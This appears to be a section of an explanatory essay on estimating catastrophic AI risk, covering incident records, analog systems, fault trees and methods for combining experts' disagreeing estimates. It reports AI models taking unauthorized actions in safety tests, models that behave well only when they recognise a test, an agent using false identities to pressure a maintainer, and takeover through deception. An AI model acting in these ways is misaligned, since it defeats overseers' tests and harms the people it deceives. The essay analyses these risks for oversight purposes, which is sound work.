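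**Models that change within months.** Mythos 5 took unauthorized action in 9 of 43 runs in the AISI test, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. These rates describe two models under one set of conditions, and some runs influenced others. If a newer model took unauthorized action less often in the same test, it might be safer or just better at recognizing tests. Nobody can run such a comparison for the main model in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI has blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.

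Nuclear analysts have had a milder version of this problem. They changed their selection rules and risk models so often that Sattison advises against using their reports to judge whether overall risk rose or fell.

### What a usable incident record would contain

Developers and testers could record most of what an analyst needs:

| Entry | Why an analyst needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model, task, tools and active safeguards | To judge which other systems the incident is evidence about |
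| Number of similar runs, including uneventful ones | To turn a count into a rate |
| Steps completed, and steps attempted without success | To place the incident on a tree |
| What stopped it, and how long that took | To separate working safeguards from luck |
| Known causes, and links to related incidents | To avoid counting one failure several times |
| The fix, and whether the behavior came back | To update the chance that people can correct the problem |
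| Complete logs and a preserved copy of the model | To replay the incident under changed conditions |
| Anything that fits no branch | To find what the tree leaves out |

Several experts could then separately estimate the chance of catastrophe given each incident and state which remaining steps they assumed. Their answers would show whether they disagreed about the facts of the incident or about the steps that never happened.

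The record would also need an owner who doesn't depend on the companies' goodwill. The NRC gives a plant's operator 30 days to comment on a precursor analysis, but the agency decides on the final version and publishes it. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page has a searchable public database of every precursor since the program began. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the METR report's page on the forum LessWrong, wanted AI investigators to have the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has after American plane crashes. If companies won't agree to that, the commenter suggested, the law should require it for any incident above a set level of severity.

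## What fails when no comparable system exists

Analysts can score a near miss at a reactor because similar pumps and valves have long failure records. The other methods also borrow from comparable systems, each for a different purpose:

| Method | What a comparable system supplies | What is left without one |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian estimate of a failure rate | The prior | A prior based on opinion |
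| Performance weights | Calibration questions that call for the same skill | Weights that experts earned on other kinds of questions |
| Scenario tree | Past accidents that suggest branches and rates | Branches and rates that experts have to imagine |
| Multiplier for missing risk | The ratio of actual to modeled failures | No basis for choosing a factor |
| Near-miss scoring | Probabilities for the steps that didn't happen | Impressions of how close it came |

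When no comparable system exists, every method except the multiplier still produces numbers. The numbers look as precise as before, so readers can easily miss that the estimates are now based on opinion rather than on such a system's record.

### One more draw from a known group

Using an analog's record means treating the new system as another member of a known group. Statisticians call the members of a group *exchangeable* if swapping their labels would leave an analyst's probabilities unchanged. Analysts assume exchangeability when they forecast a new rocket's performance from the record of other new rockets.

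Cases can be exchangeable without being identical. *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022), a blog post, reports that the statistician Oscar Kempthorne objected in 1972 to treating schools as exchangeable because they differ so much. Analysts can include known differences in the model, for example by using each school's past results as a predictor. One commenter on the post describes exchangeability as a choice about which information to use. If you know only that a medical trial comes from a certain database, you can compare it with every trial there, but once you learn that it is a phase 2 trial, the right comparison is with the other phase 2 trials.

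Adjusting an estimate for how a case differs from its comparison group requires data on the effect of that difference. An analyst can estimate how much a school's past results matter because a group of schools includes some with good past results and some with bad ones. No group on record includes systems that can outthink their operators, so analysts can't estimate from data how much that ability adds to the risk.

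Another commenter points out that exchangeability also requires the analyst to ignore the order of events. Suppose three of eight successive AI models cause a serious incident. Starting from a flat prior, the estimated probability that the ninth will cause one is 4/10, whether the incidents involved the first three models or the last three. Most people would worry more in the second case. The analyst can model a trend instead, but then has to assume that the trend will continue.

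### Candidate analogs for advanced AI

| Candidate | What it shares with advanced AI | What it lacks | Where it might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier AI models | Training methods, developers, many safeguards | The ability to defeat strong safeguards | How often the next model misbehaves |
| Conventional software | Easy copying; failures from design mistakes rather than wear | Plans of its own | Security failures around the model |
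| Corporations | Pursuit of goals, skill at finding gaps in rules | Superhuman speed; independence from human staff | How slowly regulators react |
| New rockets | Unproven designs, schedule pressure | Any ability to resist correction | Overconfidence before first use |
| Invasive species | Self-copying, spread that is hard to reverse | Planning, knowledge of its opponents | How hard removal is after escape |

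Each candidate analog may help with one or two steps of a tree, but none resembles the whole system closely enough to give a rate for the final event. People who choose different analogs can reach very different final estimates, as worried experts and skeptics did in their 2023 debate. No record can settle whether past extinctions or the usual slow pace of change is the better guide.

Earlier models are the closest match. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, studied a much easier version of this problem, in which new software takes over the same job in the same place, such as shutting down a reactor. If the old software fails on a known share *p* of demands, and an assessor has confidence *c* that the new software is no worse, the new software's expected failure probability could be as high as

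1 − (1 − p)c

If the old software's probability of failure is *p* = 0.001 and the assessor is 90% confident (*c* = 0.9) that the new software is no worse, the new software's probability of failure could be as high as about 0.10, a hundred times the old rate. Nearly all of that comes from the 10% chance that the new software is worse, because the assessor hasn't said how much worse it could be.

Even when the new system is certainly better, the old record can make a prior too optimistic. Suppose the old system's failure probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.001, and the new version reduces 0.1 to 0.01 but leaves 0.001 unchanged. The new version then passes 100 tests out of 100. An analyst who started from the old probabilities would almost rule out 0.1 and estimate the failure probability at 0.0010. The correct estimate is 0.0036, because a system with a failure probability of 0.01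 has a 37% chance of passing all 100 tests. The improvement makes the remaining fault harder to find. An AI developer who trains away a model's most common misbehavior could make the same mistake.

### Parts that nobody designed

A rocket's fault tree ends at components such as valves and seals, which have their own failure rates and can be tested separately. This breakdown fails for AI models because developers train them instead of assembling them from parts. Touzet and colleagues cite a 2025 expert report that compares our understanding of these models to our understanding of growing brains or biological cells. Under a branch such as "the model pursues a harmful goal", nobody can yet identify components to test separately.

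Engineers do design the equipment around the model, such as access controls, monitors and shutdown systems, so they can estimate its failure rates. They can also treat the model as a single black-box component and measure how often it misbehaves. But Touzet and colleagues doubt that a model's behavior in a laboratory can establish what it will do elsewhere. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for a Georgetown University think tank, cites a study in which AI models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. Experts still don't know how a real crisis would develop or how far people would defer to an AI system's advice.

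### Tests that the system may recognize

If an AI model can distinguish a test from real use, which a valve in a launch system can't, then uneventful tests may provide little evidence about the model's behavior in use, and the usual Bayesian update no longer works.

Suppose an analyst gives a model a 60% chance of being safe, a 30% chance of causing harm in 5% of runs, both in tests and in real use, and a 10% chance of causing harm in 5% of real runs but never in tests. The expected rate of harm in real use is 2%. After 200 clean tests, the analyst can practically rule out the second possibility. The chance that the model causes harm only in real use rises from 10% to 14%, and the expected rate of harm falls to 0.7%, where it would stay even after another million clean tests.

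Bad results are still informative, because a model that was hiding bad behavior would not have shown them. Records from real use also help, as long as the model doesn't treat some of that use as a test. But good results are the ones a developer most wants to cite, and the analyst can't take a run of them at face value.

### Attackers and defenders who adapt

Suppose guards stop 95% of intruders at the front door and 50% at the back door. If intruders choose a door at random, 27.5% get in. Once they learn which door is weaker, 50% get in, and a better guard at the front makes no difference. Each door's failure rate is the same as before, but the overall rate rises because intruders respond to the weaknesses that a fault tree treats as fixed.

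Jackson and colleagues note that existing cybersecurity frameworks were built for human attackers whose abilities are fairly stable. These frameworks can't represent AI systems acting as attackers, or abilities that improve so quickly that a weakness once hard to exploit becomes easy.

Defenders adapt too. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) review estimates of existential hazards in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* and point out that taking a threat seriously may lead people to reduce it. A high estimate could turn out to be too high because people believed it. Beard et al. generally assume that people will keep making about the same effort as when the estimate was made, and suspect that this overstates future risk. An analyst estimating AI risk can likewise state which attackers and defenses an estimate assumes and when it expires. Such an estimate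 may be useful for the next year but can't be carried forward to 2070.

### An event that leaves nobody to learn from it

Analysts can't learn the rate of a catastrophe from past accidents if people can't recover from the first one.

The absence of such a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence that the risk is low, because people looking back will always find that they have survived, even if their chances were poor. Beard and colleagues describe the "anthropic shadow", the gap in the historical record left by events that nobody would have survived to document.

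Data on smaller events can partly substitute for a comparable system. Researchers have estimated the chance of extremely deadly biological attacks by assuming that deaths follow a power law, a curve that relates the frequency of large events to that of small ones. This works only if large events arise in the same way as small ones. An AI takeover might not arise in the same way as smaller AI incidents, since an AI system might cause no visible harm until it was strong enough to succeed.

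### The Shuttle was unprecedented too

The Shuttle as a whole also had no close predecessor, but solid-fuel boosters had a track record, and Weatherwax's early risk estimate came within a factor of three of NASA's later figure for the first flight. This is a good reason to keep trying to estimate AI risk even though nobody has operated a comparable system.

Beard and colleagues describe how researchers use the same approach for other events that have never happened. To estimate the chance that research on modified flu viruses would start a pandemic, they multiply the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that biosecurity then fails, since both are easier to estimate than the chance of a pandemic. But two teams that used the same simple model for this risk got answers more than seven orders of magnitude apart, so breaking an event into familiar steps doesn't guarantee agreement.

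Historical records exist for some steps in AI trees. Criminals have long stolen passwords, companies have lost control of secret data, and regulators have taken months or years to respond to new technologies. But a path's probability is the product of its steps' probabilities, so it is at least as uncertain as the least certain step. If records narrow three steps to within a factor of two, and the fourth is known only to lie between 0.1% and 50%, the fourth alone leaves the path's probability uncertain by a factor of 500.

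Historical records may cover most of the steps in a pathway to catastrophe through AI misuse. For loss of control, the step that decides the outcome usually has no such record, such as whether safeguards hold against a system more capable than the people who built the safeguards. Drawing the pathway as a tree still shows which steps lack evidence, which an overall guess would hide.

### When experts disagree about the tree

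In the cases so far, the experts could share a diagram. Jackson and colleagues note that with catastrophic AI risk, people often disagree about the structure of the scenarios as well as the numbers in them. Combining the answers then fails, because two experts who each put 10% on the same branch may have different events in mind.

Barrett and Baum cite Keith (1996), *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments*, for the view that it is sometimes better to leave estimates separate. They also report that Morgan and Henrion, in a 1990 book on uncertainty, advise analysts to find the inputs that matter most and explain how the result depends on them, rather than merging all the values.

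In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan argues that if experts rely on very different models of the science, their combined distribution may not represent anyone's judgment, and prefers to show the range of their judgments. Morgan warns analysts never to feed a combined distribution into a non-linear model, which also applies to trees that multiply uncertain probabilities. Morgan also doubts that predictive expertise exists for some questions, particularly those that depend on how people and societies behave, as several steps in an AI catastrophe tree do.

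*Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, reaches a similar conclusion. It suggests that when experts disagree, analysts may do best to run the analysis separately with each judgment and see how the result changes.

### Bostrom and Goertzel in one tree

In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) modeled a disagreement between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Bostrom expects a dangerous AI to behave well until it is strong enough to take over. Goertzel expects it to reveal its bad values before it learns to deceive people convincingly, which Baum and colleagues call the "sordid stumble".

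Bostrom and Goertzel also disagree about values. Bostrom thinks it is very hard to give an AI the values people want, and that an AI would try to keep whatever values it had. Goertzel thinks giving an AI the values people want is hard but manageable, and that superintelligent minds may converge on similar values, which might or might not suit humans.

Baum and colleagues assigned each position a probability in ASI-PATH, the fault tree in which six conditions must all hold. They gave the three undisputed conditions a probability of 1.

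| Condition | Bostrom's view | Goertzel's view | Weight on Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| People fail to make the AI's goals safe | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| The AI fails to make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| All three | 0.51 | 0.10 | |

Baum and colleagues inferred these numbers from published arguments rather than getting them from Bostrom and Goertzel, and set the weights by their own judgment of who was right on each point. Those weights give a 25% chance of catastrophe, and weighting the two men equally at each step gives 26%. Averaging Bostrom's and Goertzel's totals would give 31%, because multiplying the steps before averaging gives a different result from averaging first. Baum and colleagues expect that more realistic values for the other three conditions would lower all these figures, possibly by orders of magnitude.

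Later events can weaken the basis for such judgments. Baum and colleagues gave the sordid stumble a weight of 0.9, partly because the AI systems of 2017 were far from able to outwit people with elaborate lies. In July 2026 an AI agent used false identities to pressure a software maintainer, which weakens that reason, but the attempt failed and people discovered it, much as Goertzel would have predicted. Even swapping the weights on that step raises the total only from 25% to 29%, so the argument about deception matters less in this model than the arguments about values.

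The tree also helps explain why the two disagree about what to do. Bostrom favors strictly isolating an AI project, while Goertzel thinks contact with people would help an AI learn human values. Suppose isolation cut the chance that containment fails by a third. It would still be worthwhile unless it also raised the chance that people fail to give the AI safe goals by at least half. On Bostrom's numbers that can't happen, because the chance is already 0.9, but on Goertzel's, an increase from 0.4 to 0.6 would cancel the benefit. A combined estimate of 25% would hide the fact that each man's recommendation makes sense given his own probabilities.

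This worked because both views could be expressed in the same categories. An expert who thinks the main danger comes from people misusing AI would be unable to express that view in them.

### The case for a single number

Analysts who refuse to combine experts' estimates leave the job to someone with less training in it. Clemen and Winkler (1999), who discuss ways of combining experts' distributions, give a simple reason for consulting several experts, which is to get as much information as possible. An untrained reader is less able to use that information. Beard and colleagues argue that people must prioritize some risks over others and trade one against another, which requires quantifying them. A government with one budget for pandemics and AI has to divide it, and any division implies a view of the relative risks. If analysts hand over a range, an official will probably combine the estimates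 privately, without recording the weights.

Words are not a good substitute for numerical probabilities. Morgan reports that members of a US Environmental Protection Agency science panel differed by four orders of magnitude on the lowest probability they would call "likely".

This argument is persuasive when a decision depends on the exact probability, but many decisions depend only on whether the risk is above some threshold. Baum and colleagues note that even Goertzel's 10% could justify extensive regulation, so whether the estimate is 10% or 51% wouldn't affect that decision.

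### One disagreement, several methods

Lohn uses 0.1% for the skeptics' estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe and 25% for the worried group's. The simple average is 12.6%, which neither group believes.

**Probability intervals.** The simplest alternative is to report the interval, 0.1% to 25%. EFSA's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* also allows individual experts to give bounds instead of a single probability. Littlewood and colleagues use a related method, in which an assessor makes only a limited statement, such as being 80% sure that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. They then calculate the highest expected failure probability consistent with that statement. In this example, it is 0.20 before any tests and about 0.0011 after 1,000 tests without a failure. For a step that nobody can test, it stays at 0.20.

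**Belief and Plausibility.** Lohn proposes separating the evidence for an event from ignorance about it. Imagine a die with one star and two blanks on the three sides you have seen. *Belief* in a star is 1/6, because you know of one star. *Plausibility* is 4/6, because only two sides definitely lack one. A reasonable probability is 1/3, the share of stars on the sides you have seen. Lohn would have experts divide their confidence between catastrophe, no catastrophe and ignorance, and calculates the probability from the first two:

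P = C / (C + N)

A group could reach 25% with C = 0.25 and N = 0.75, which leaves no ignorance, or with C = 0.001 and N = 0.003, which leaves ignorance at 0.996. The skeptics and the worried group could both have a Belief in catastrophe of 0.0005 if the skeptics had much more evidence against it. They would then disagree about the evidence against catastrophe rather than the evidence for it. Nobody asked them the extra question that would show whether this was so.

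Combining the answers is harder. Suppose one group gives catastrophe a probability of 0.1%, the other gives it 25%, and neither assigns any weight to ignorance. Their agreement on catastrophe has a weight of 0.001 × 0.25, or 0.00025, and their agreement on no catastrophe has a weight of 0.999 × 0.75, or about 0.749. The remaining weight, about 0.25, is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, which gives catastrophe a probability of 0.03%. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 0.03% and a Plausibility of 25%.

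Dempster's rule gives a lower probability than either group's estimate because it treats the estimates as independent evidence and starts from even odds, so an estimate of 25% counts as evidence against catastrophe. These groups had debated the same arguments, so their estimates were not independent. For such cases, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which is closer to averaging and gives 1.8% with equal weights and no ignorance.

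The choice of combination rule matters even when experts nearly agree. In Lohn's example, two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe have a combined Belief anywhere from 0.03 to 0.32, depending on the rule and on how much ignorance the analyst assumes. Lohn calls this an important shortcoming and concedes that experts may be less accurate with these quantities than with probabilities, which they have practiced more. The two extra questions, about the strength of the evidence for and against, seem more useful than the arithmetic for combining the answers.

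The analyst can keep several models side by side, with a separate tree for each group. For example, the worried group's 25% might come from AI systems escaping control, and the skeptics' 0.1% mainly from people misusing AI. Some analysts also ask experts how likely each model is to be right. Morgan describes a study in which experts judged the relative likelihood of rival theories of how formaldehyde causes cancer. For AI, experts might refuse to put any weight on a model they consider confused.

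**Ranking safeguards without a total.** Each tree can also show how much of the risk a safeguard would remove. In this invented example, the safeguards cost the same:

| Safeguard | Share of risk removed, worried group's tree | Share of risk removed, skeptics' tree |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger containment | 20% | 5% |
| Stricter control over who uses the AI | 2% | 40% |
| Authority to halt a running system | 30% | 20% |

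Halting authority reduces risk more than containment does in both trees, so the analyst can rank those two without deciding which group is right. The ranking of halting authority and user controls depends on the tree. In the worried group's tree, halting authority removes 7.5 percentage points of risk and user controls remove 0.5. In the skeptics' tree, user controls remove 0.04 points and halting authority removes 0.02. Because the gap is so much larger in the worried group's tree, halting authority is the better choice for anyone who gives that tree more than about a 0.3% chance of being right.

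That result is weaker than it may look, because any model with a very high risk estimate will dominate this kind of comparison. The analyst still has to decide whether to take the worried group's 25% seriously.

### Decisions that hold across the range

Suppose a safeguard removes a fifth of the risk in either tree and costs $10 billion, and that avoiding the catastrophe is worth $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output. The safeguard is worth buying if the risk is above

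$10 billion / (0.2 × $100 trillion) = 0.05%

The whole range from 0.1% to 25% is above that threshold, so the skeptics and the worried group should both pay for it. If a long pause in AI development also removed a fifth of the risk but cost $1 trillion, the threshold would rise to 5%. That is inside the range, so the two groups should disagree about the pause.

The case for the $10 billion safeguard is still open to objection, because the ends of the range are two groups' estimates and the true risk could lie outside them. Someone who puts the risk at 0.01% should reject even this measure, while someone who values humanity's future at far more than $100 trillion should accept a higher price. To judge the pause, analysts need to know only whether the risk is above 5%, not its exact value, so the most useful evidence would be on the steps that could move an estimate across that threshold.
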